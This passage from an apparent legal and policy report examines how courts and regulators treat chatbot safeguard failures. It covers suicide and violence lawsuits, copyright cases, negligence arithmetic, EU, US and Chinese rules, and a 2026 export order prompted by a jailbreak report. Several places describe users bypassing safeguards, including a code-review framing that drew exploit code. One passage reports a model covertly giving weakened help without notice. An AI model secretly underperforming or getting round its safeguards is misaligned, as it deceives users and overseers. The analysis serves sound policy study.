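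OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology* (Booth, 2025) reports that the company attributed the death to Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and denied that the chatbot caused it. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times in about nine months, according to Storyboard18, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI also said he broke its terms of use by getting around its protective measures.

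Both sides seem to accept that Adam got past some safeguards, but they disagree about whether that excuses OpenAI. In California, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. More ordinary misuse can reduce damages in proportion to the user's share of fault.

OpenAI's list of causes, quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, includes "unforeseeable use". But it's hard to call bypassing safeguards unforeseeable when the terms of use forbid it. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI also wrote on its blog that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The 100 referrals are evidence of some care, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected a user in danger.

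OpenAI may have a better argument about causation. The parents must show that the chatbot's replies were a substantial cause of the death. Henderson and colleagues warn that this is difficult in suicide cases, because the existing standards give defendants a reason to blame the victim's mental state. They also discuss *Commonwealth v. Carter*, in which a Massachusetts court upheld a young woman's manslaughter conviction for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself. Words alone can therefore be enough to hold someone responsible for a suicide, at least when that person uses them recklessly. With a product defect claim, the parents would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI was reckless.

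The case has moved slowly. In February, a California Superior Court judge grouped it with 11 other suits and paused them all until another judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the grouping, which the Raines opposed. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the claimants' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By December 1 the coordinated group had 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

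### When the user harms someone else

When a crime victim never used the chatbot, the developer can't argue that the victim agreed to its terms of use or ignored its warnings, so it blames the user who committed the crime.

In American negligence law, another person's crime often breaks the chain of causation, but not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a hotel that leaves a guest's door with a broken lock can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. Developers use refusal training and filters as hotels use locks, because they expect some people to have criminal plans, so they will struggle to argue that misuse in general was unforeseeable. They can still argue that their safeguards were good enough or that nobody could have predicted the particular crime.

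OpenAI is making a related argument in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that in October the company asked a federal court to dismiss the suits, arguing that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product. The claimants amended their suits, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the new versions too, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

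The defence based on factual information resembles the idea of capability gain. If an attacker could have found the same facts with a search engine, the chatbot's answer may have made no difference to the crime. The defence is weaker if the chatbot also encouraged the attacker or helped turn scattered facts into a plan.

Claimants have a harder time showing that a developer aided a crime than that it was negligent, because negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack, although the claimants argued that the companies knew the terrorist group used their sites. Henderson and colleagues conclude from the case that a developer probably isn't liable for aiding a crime just because it knows in general that its model gives dangerous help.

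Knowledge about one particular user is much stronger evidence. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI over a former boyfriend who she feared would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that she alleges negligence, defective design and failure to warn. A judge soon ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

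OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. Her lawyer says the company had refused to act for months. The date of the first warning could matter more than any jailbreak statistic, because blocking one account doesn't affect other users. So a developer that ignores a specific warning can't defend itself by arguing that stricter filters would block harmless requests.

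The same conversations can also lead to claims from different victims. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that both suits include claims of strict liability, negligence and wrongful death.

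After a man killed his mother and himself, both estates sued OpenAI. In April 2026, a federal judge let the son's estate's case continue alongside the mother's. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports the judge's reasoning that encouraging harm to others isn't necessarily the same issue as encouraging self-harm. The judge didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable for either death. OpenAI may be able to reduce any damages it owes the son's estate by blaming him, but his mother took no part in his conversations with ChatGPT.

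A developer would have a better defence if the user had deliberately jailbroken the model than it has in these cases. Henderson and colleagues imagine someone who uses an elaborate jailbreak to bully vulnerable people online. They think a court might treat that person as a superseding cause, which would relieve the developer of liability, especially if the person had heavily modified the system. But a claimant could still argue that reasonable precautions would have stopped the attack. The effort the attacker needed would then be useful evidence, because a developer whose safeguards took experts seven hours to break has a better case than one whose safeguards failed in ten minutes to a published technique.

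### When the claimant writes the prompt

Copyright owners often write the prompts themselves, because they need to show that a model can reproduce their work. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and its complaint included many examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of the newspaper's articles almost word for word.

In February 2024, OpenAI accused The New York Times of paying someone to hack its products. OpenAI said that the newspaper needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the results, that the prompts included parts of the articles, and that normal people don't use ChatGPT this way. The Times replied that it had supplied only the opening words or sentences of its articles and that looking for evidence of copying isn't hacking.

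Whether the prompts were abnormal matters more for some claims than for others. If a model can continue an article word for word, it must have learned the text, however strange the prompt. The output therefore supports a claim that the developer copied the article during training. But output from an abnormal prompt is much weaker evidence that ordinary users read articles on ChatGPT instead of paying the newspaper.

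In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims proceed, including the claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users. A court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The conversations should be much better evidence of normal use than the newspaper's own prompts. The sample would include about 20 conversations with a copied article if the rate were one in a million, but at one in 100 million there would be an 82% chance of finding none.

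A claimant may also need evidence that someone other than itself obtained the copies. In March 2025, a judge dismissed music publishers' claim that Anthropic contributed to its users' infringement, because the publishers hadn't adequately alleged infringement by anyone but their own side. She let an amended version of the claim proceed that October.

Safeguards have also helped developers in copyright cases. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (June 2025), the judge noted that Anthropic had put filters between the model and its users, and that the plaintiffs didn't allege that any infringing copies had reached the public. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, the judge found that even adversarial prompts could get Meta's Llama models to produce no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Both judges treated the training as fair use, although the judge in *Bartz* didn't excuse Anthropic's library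 of pirated books. But the research on recited text shows that a Llama model and a Claude model could each reproduce some other books nearly in full, so the rulings provide limited protection against an author with better evidence.

In Germany, OpenAI lost a case to GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. GEMA had obtained the lyrics of nine songs from ChatGPT with simple requests. OpenAI argued that users produced the outputs and were responsible for them. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held OpenAI responsible because it had chosen the training data and run the model, and the simple prompts hadn't provoked the result. The court might have ruled differently if GEMA had used an elaborate jailbreak.

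The Munich court also held that a model contains a copy of any lyrics it has memorised. On this view, a developer can infringe copyright even if its filter blocks every output that contains them. The judgment wasn't final when issued. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had held that an image generator's model wasn't an infringing copy because it didn't store Getty's images. Getty had dropped its separate copyright claim about outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

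### Section 230 and the design of the model

American developers may have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, it protects a website that hosts a defamatory comment, but not the person who wrote the comment.

A chatbot doesn't fit either role exactly. Henderson and colleagues argue that its protection would depend on how the developer built it.

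| Design | Source of the answer's words | Chance of immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes existing pages only | Other people | Fairly good, unless the quotation changes the meaning |
| Finds pages and paraphrases them | Partly other people, partly the model | Uncertain |
| Writes from patterns in its training data | Mostly the model | Poor in most cases |
| Writes after training on examples from the company's contractors | The model, shaped by the company | Probably worse |

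Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a company less likely to have immunity. When the company pays people to write example answers and compare replies, the chatbot's output looks more like the company's own speech. Ratings from ordinary users might preserve more of the immunity, but users can manipulate a model by submitting bad ratings. The law could therefore give developers a reason to avoid using paid raters, even though that method is safer.

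This incentive is probably weak. The developer of a model that writes new text is unlikely to have immunity even without RLHF, so it loses little by adding RLHF. Section 230 also doesn't cover some claims about defective products, which gives claimants one reason to focus on a chatbot's design.

Later rulings about social media have not made immunity for chatbots more likely. Henderson and colleagues cited a court's dismissal of a suit against TikTok over a deadly challenge that the app had recommended to a child. In August 2024, a federal appeals court revived much of that suit, reasoning that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech. If recommending someone else's video counts as a company's own speech, generating a new answer probably does too. However, other appeals courts have read Section 230's immunity more broadly, and the TikTok ruling doesn't bind them.

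### Negligence, defective design and failure to warn

If the developer has no immunity, a court has to decide whether it broke a legal duty. The fact that safeguards are known to be imperfect can help either side, depending on the claim.

**Negligence** is a failure to take reasonable care. A common guide, from a 1947 American case, is that a precaution is required if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of harm without it and $L$ is the size of the loss. The formula assumes that the precaution would prevent the harm.

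The developer has a stronger defense if no better safeguard was available at a reasonable cost, and a weaker one if it knew about a particular weakness and didn't use an inexpensive fix. A general warning that no safeguard is perfect doesn't show that the developer took care over the safeguard at issue.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court accepted a version of the developer's argument, ruling that releasing a chatbot that sometimes makes mistakes isn't negligent in itself. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable developer would.

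OpenAI's warnings about errors also helped. Henderson and colleagues had predicted that such warnings would rarely prevent liability for defamation unless they led the reader to disbelieve the output. The journalist hadn't believed the accusation, so the case fits their exception. This reasoning helps OpenAI much less in a case like Raine, where the alleged harm didn't depend on believing a false statement.

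A **defective design** claim concerns the product rather than the developer's conduct. In many states, a claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A developer can defend itself by showing that every known design has the same weakness.

Competitors' products can undermine that defence. Someone suing the developer of a model that did badly in FAR.AI's test could point to the models that did well to show that a better design was possible. The claimant would also have to show that such a design would have prevented this injury. If the attacker would have got past the better safeguards too, the difference between the designs didn't cause the harm.

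Under one of California's tests, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that claims no better design was practical would then need evidence. In Raine, the parents may not need to show that OpenAI could have trained a better model, because ending or escalating a conversation after repeated warnings is a much simpler alternative.

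Product liability law may not apply to a chatbot's words. Henderson and colleagues note that courts haven't applied it to pure speech, and that one court refused to hold the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia liable for describing a deadly mushroom as edible. The judge in Garcia allowed product claims about the design of the Character.AI app, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. This distinction is harder to apply to refusal training than to features such as memory, because the purpose of refusal training is to change what the chatbot writes.

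A developer's knowledge that its safeguards are imperfect helps claimants most in a claim for **failure to warn**, because a maker generally has to warn about dangers it knows about. A notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes may be enough warning about a wrong date, but a parent would hardly learn from it that safeguards might weaken during months of conversation. The developer can reply that the danger was obvious or that nobody would have acted on a better warning. A warning also does not help a victim who never uses the product.

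Overstating a product's safety can also break consumer protection law. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it made unfounded safety claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that some of the complaints describe guardrails as easy to get around. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, write that the suits concern how OpenAI marketed and designed ChatGPT.

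Under these laws, states generally don't need to prove that a particular answer injured someone. They may only need to show that the developer promised more safety than it delivered. A jailbreak that causes no harm could therefore still be useful evidence. A developer could protect itself by accurately describing how often its safeguards fail.

### What a wider safety margin costs

The negligence formula can be applied to a developer's choice of safety margin. In the earlier example, a chatbot received 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. Suppose the developer is choosing between the threshold that blocks 0.05% of the harmless requests and the one that blocks 0.5%.

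| | Narrower margin | Wider margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked per year | 1.8 million | 18.3 million |
| Harmful requests missed per year | 1,825 | 365 |

The wider margin stops 1,460 more harmful requests a year and blocks about 16.4 million more harmless ones. Suppose each mistaken block wastes five cents' worth of a user's time, and one in 1,000 missed harmful requests leads to a serious injury with a loss of $5 million. The wider margin then wastes about $820,000 worth of users' time each year and prevents about 1.5 injuries, or $7.3 million in losses. Under the formula, choosing the narrower margin would be careless.

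If one missed request in 100,000 leads to an injury, the wider margin prevents only $73,000 in losses and isn't required. The two options break even at about one injury per 8,900 missed requests. A developer's liability could therefore depend heavily on how much a recovered answer helps someone do harm, which is the hardest of these numbers to measure.

Mistaken blocks can also injure people. Suppose one blocked request in 10 million leads to a serious injury because someone doesn't get urgent advice, such as a parent whose child has just inhaled gas from mixed cleaners. The additional blocks would cause about 1.6 injuries a year, slightly more than the wider margin prevents. The narrower margin would then be safer, even in the first case.

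A court probably wouldn't calculate the answer this precisely. It would also hear from one injured claimant but not from the millions of people who benefited from the narrower margin. A developer that wants to defend its choice needs good records of the harmless requests its model refused, as well as of the attacks it missed.

### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product, and it applies whether or not the maker was careless. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt.

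Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and its ability to learn after release. Foreseeable use can include misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and the introductory text gives children's behaviour as an example. A teenager's rewording of a question after a refusal would probably fit this description more easily than a jailbreak that an expert spent a week building.

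The argument that nothing better existed helps developers less under the directive. The directive allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although individual countries may limit it. Jailbreaks are a well-known weakness, so a developer could seldom rely on this defence. The developer could instead argue that people aren't entitled to expect perfect safeguards. A competitor's better product doesn't by itself prove a defect, but it may influence what a court thinks people can expect.

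Claimants also get help proving their case. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the developer doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The developer can rebut either presumption. These rules could matter a great deal for chatbots, because outsiders usually can't inspect the filters or run the model without them.

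An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce what a developer owes a victim if a defect also caused the harm. The victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate that amount. While a product is under its control, a developer also remains responsible for defects that arise from its updates or from its failure to provide updates needed for safety. Leaving a reported jailbreak unfixed in a hosted chatbot could count as such a failure.

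The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't help a newspaper whose articles a chatbot copied. Models put on the market before the deadline stay under the older rules, but a substantial later modification can bring a model under the new ones.

It is still uncertain whether the directive covers harmful advice. Its introductory text excludes information, such as the content of e-books, from the definition of a product. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though it printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is the same kind of information. A claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the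 answer, a question the newspaper case didn't address.

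## Laws and orders that set a standard for outputs

If a chatbot explains the poisonous gas in reply to one disguised request in 10,000, it breaks a rule that forbids the answer. Whether it satisfies a rule that requires reasonable safeguards depends on what other developers can manage. It easily passes a rule that allows a 5% failure rate. Governments have tried something like each of these rules. The United States restricted a model after a report that its safeguards could be bypassed, the European Union requires adequate safeguards against two kinds of sexual material, and China publishes pass marks for safety tests.

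### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The same day, it gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees. This type of letter, called an "is-informed" letter, imposes a licence requirement on one company without a general rule. Mayer Brown calls the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented.

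The order targeted foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) describes a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model stopped responding at 9:59 p.m.

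The government's reasons are known mainly through Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order. Anthropic's statement that evening, quoted by Willison, said the letter cited national security without giving details, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic later identified the source as the report by Amazon researchers. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that when the controls ended, Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but that remark doesn't explain what had been wrong with the model.

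Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow. It said the technique amounted to having the model review and repair some code, which defenders do every day. It also said that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that weaker models could do the same work. But the passages Willison quotes understate what the researchers obtained. They mention only finding flaws, whereas Anthropic acknowledged on June 30 that the model had also written code to exploit one of them.

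By Anthropic's account, a fairly mild output led to a severe sanction, so the order had much the same effect as a buffer zone. Officials may have taken the output as a sign that the model could produce worse ones. Without the government's reasoning, it is impossible to tell whether officials had evidence of this or knew something about the technique that Anthropic left out.

### How the controls ended

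On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed to three things:

- to look for security risks and deal with them before others exploit them
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
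- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

Anthropic's own commitments are more specific. It promised to give designated officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers with the government before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It said it would work with competitors on a voluntary security standard.

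None of these published commitments forbids a specific output or sets a maximum failure rate. So although an output prompted the order, the order led only to duties about process, apart from the new filter that Anthropic trained against the reported technique.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that its order had treated as inadequate. Both judgments could be right, because even very strong safeguards may be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. But the order must then have applied a standard that ordinary good practice would not meet.

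Outside observers were mostly critical or cautious. Willison, a software developer, called the order "nuts". Mayer Brown warned that it created uncertainty for the AI and cloud-computing industries. In CyberScoop, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, called the end of the controls "good news". According to the same article, the new filter will probably make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

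### What a ban on outputs rewards

A developer that could lose its product over one output has a strong reason to block anything similar. The new filter's additional false alarms on coding requests are consistent with that incentive. Fable 5's safeguards were already strict before the order. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy calling them "a little too trigger-happy" at launch. Karpathy had joined Anthropic the month before, so he had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

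A vague standard adds to the pressure to block too much. A developer under a published rule against working instructions for a nerve agent at least knows where it can stop blocking. The order against Fable 5 included no public threshold, so Anthropic has to guess which output might bring the controls back, and it is safer for the company to block more than it may need to.

A ban can also encourage a developer to make answers worse without saying so. Goldman reports that Fable 5 initially gave deliberately weakened help, without notice, to people building advanced AI models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3,000 requests a day on a service that receives 10 million. After researchers protested, the company apologized and made the restriction visible. No law required the restriction, but a developer under a strict ban might find the same approach convenient,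 and a count of refusals wouldn't reveal it.

If a report of one bypass can shut a product down worldwide, a developer also has a reason to let fewer people test it, which could hinder outside research. Anthropic responded by inviting more reports through a new programme on the security platform HackerOne, but a company with weaker safeguards might not do the same.

A ban can still stop a dangerous product quickly, without a regulator first having to show that the developer was careless. This advantage matters a great deal if a bypass really does give novices expert help with a weapon, but much less if, as Anthropic claims, the same help remains available from an open model that nobody can recall.

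### Europe's ban on two kinds of sexual material

The EU's ban depends on how well a developer protected its system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate imagery of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect on December 2, 2026. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that the ban followed international outrage over sexualized images of real people that the chatbot Grok had produced.

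If a system is intended to make such material, its provider breaks the ban by putting it on the market, whatever safeguards it has. A system with other purposes, such as a general image generator, falls under the ban only if three conditions are met:

- The way the system is built makes the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- A user can get it "without requiring significant technical modification".
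- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent the outcome, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and that correct misuse once someone observes or reports it.

The regulation's introductory text supports a reading of "reliably prevent" that doesn't demand perfection. Under that text, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Its examples include refusal training, content filters, abuse detection and cleaning of the training data. Introductory text helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a developer shouldn't rely on "sufficiently reduce" alone.

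A jailbreak doesn't automatically excuse the provider. Under the introductory text, safeguards must take account of foreseeable circumvention that doesn't involve significant technical modification. A provider therefore has to expect users to reword refused requests, and has to act when someone reports a wording that works. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* interprets the ban as covering general-purpose generators that lack reasonable safeguards. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) agrees that a provider can break the ban without intending its system to produce the banned material.

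Two of the conditions are hard to apply to the evidence about safeguards. The first is reproducibility, for which the regulation sets no numerical threshold. If an image appears once in 100 attempts at the same prompt, a patient user could reproduce it, but a casual user would probably conclude that the filter worked.

The other is "significant technical modification". An experiment described earlier removed most of a small language model's refusals with six adjustments to its weights. If regulators judge a modification by the skill it takes, retraining may count as significant, and the developer of an open model would have little responsibility for retrained copies. If they judge it by the time and money it takes, retraining may not count, and many open image models could break the ban. However, the introductory text says that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the developer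 released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. The Commission's draft guidelines may settle the point. They are open for comment until January 8, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

Testing whether a system can produce child abuse material may itself produce some, which raises a legal problem. The ban exempts such activity where national law allows it, and the introductory text lists red-teaming as an example. A developer in a country that does not allow such testing may be unable to measure how often its safeguards fail.

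### Enforcement, and what the European rule rewards

National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the first day, the Commission also used a separate law on digital services to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps on their services.

UA.News, citing the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reports that nine of the ten most popular websites for undressing people in pictures were still accessible in the EU that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities to enforce the AI Act. These sites exist to make the banned images, so nobody has to decide whether their safeguards are adequate. The difficulty is finding and stopping the operators, and a better definition of safeguards wouldn't help with that. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026)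 accepts that the harms are real but criticizes lawmakers for rushing the ban through the wrong procedure.

For mainstream developers, the rule rewards keeping up with competitors, recording what they tested and fixing reported weaknesses quickly. A single failure gives them less reason to panic than it would under an absolute ban. But the rule doesn't penalize over-refusal. It allows medical images, virtual clothes fitting and consensual nudity, yet a company that blocks all of these still complies. Many companies will probably block some of them because the fines are so high.

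This caution prevents less legitimate use than it would in cybersecurity, because few people need a realistic nude image of a particular stranger, while programmers look for flaws in software every day. A standard of reliable prevention is therefore easier to justify for intimate imagery than for code, and its success in Europe would be limited evidence that the same wording would work for hacking tools.

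### Duties for the largest general-purpose models

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose models, including the language models behind chatbots. Their developers must document how they built a model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains that these rules apply to any developer that places a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

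The EU AI Act places further duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk when training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too, although the developer may contest the decision. The developer must test the model with adversarial prompts, assess and reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer could violate the Act by failing to look for jailbreaks or by not acting on a serious one it found, but a successful jailbreak isn't in itself a violation.

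California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to publish a report with each new frontier model. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The bill legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped this ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

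| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty concerning safeguards | Test with adversarial prompts, then assess and reduce risks | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

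SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by results, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes information that a model outputs if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion resembles the idea of capability gain, except that it leaves out competing models, so information available only from rival chatbots could still count.

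The federal government treated Amazon's discovery as an emergency, but California's law, the leading state law, probably wouldn't have required an incident report. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires actual harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that significantly increases the danger. A bypass that researchers find and that harms no one usually meets neither condition.

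Laws like SB 53 put little direct pressure on developers to block harmless requests, because no particular answer triggers a fine. They do give developers a reason to promise little in their plans. A company that commits to a week of testing by outside experts breaks the law if it skips that week, but a violation would be hard to prove if it had promised only to test "as appropriate". Publishing the plans partly corrects for this, since customers, journalists and competitors can compare them. But the laws don't set a minimum level of protection for any output.

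### China's pass marks

China comes closest to tolerating a measured failure rate. Its current national standard for chatbots and similar services, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports the registration process for services that could influence public opinion, so providers have good reason to follow it.

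The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. Some concern violence, discrimination or privacy, and others concern political content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. At least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must contain none of the 31 risks. An appendix gives reference methods for the tests.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of outputs acceptable |
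| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

In the content test, people check one sample of 1,000 outputs and software checks another, and the model must pass both checks. Providers are supposed to update the question banks at least once a month.

The 10% failure rate that the standard allows seems to apply to the model without an output filter, because the standard defines model-generated content as what the model produces before any further processing. Providers must separately screen what users enter and announce rules for suspending service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The finished product could fail much less often than the test result suggests, although the standard sets no pass mark for the product as a whole.

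The pass mark also weights all failures equally, whether the output is an insult about someone's occupation or a dangerous instruction. A model whose only failures in 1,000 outputs were 50 insults would score 95%, the same as one whose only failures were 50 dangerous instructions. A regulator would need a separate and far stricter limit for outputs about weapons.

### What a clean test can establish

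Suppose a provider goes beyond the minimum and puts all 500 questions in a refusal bank to its chatbot, which refuses every one. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the chatbot fails on a fraction $p$ of such questions, and the questions are a random sample, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ questions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

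$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 500 questions, the limit is about 0.6%. The next table converts such limits into yearly failures for the service in earlier examples, which receives 100 harmful requests a day, or 36,500 a year.

| Questions asked, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Harmful answers per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | About 360 |
| 500 | 0.6% | About 220 |
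| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 110 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 36 |

Under the standard, a model may answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass. With exactly 15 failures, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7.6%. A model with a true failure rate of 7% has about a 10% chance of passing on one random sample. If its provider could keep drawing new samples until the model passed, the model would have more than a 50% chance of passing within seven samples.

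Larger samples help only with common failures. Showing that a chatbot fails less than once in a million requests would take about 3 million questions without a failure. At that scale, a grader's mistakes would probably far outnumber the real failures.

The calculation also applies only to questions like the ones in the bank. If those are all plainly worded, 500 refusals don't show how the model handles adversarial prompts. The standard requires providers to monitor for malicious inputs, but its reference method checks for monitoring systems and records and doesn't score how well the model resists an attack. An attack success rate could help measure that resistance if the standard also specified how much skill and time the attackers had.

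Providers can also train a model to pass the test. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is sensible during development, but if the final assessment uses the same questions, a high score may show only that the model has learned them. Monthly updates to the bank reduce this problem if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

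### A limit on refusing too much

Unlike the American order and the European ban, the Chinese standard limits over-refusal. A provider can't pass both of its tests just by making its filter stricter, because a chatbot that refused everything would fail all 500 questions it should answer, despite passing all 500 it should refuse. The main text also directs providers to answer every question that isn't obviously extreme or an obvious attempt to obtain illegal or unhealthy information.

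In practice the limit covers only the subjects in the question bank. The reference method requires questions about China's political system, culture and history, among other things, and about gender, age, occupation and health. It doesn't specifically require questions about protein design or software flaws. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused most often in the biology test described earlier, and questions on the required subjects wouldn't necessarily reveal that. The standard's translators at Georgetown University also think it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter requirements while its AI companies compete fiercely.
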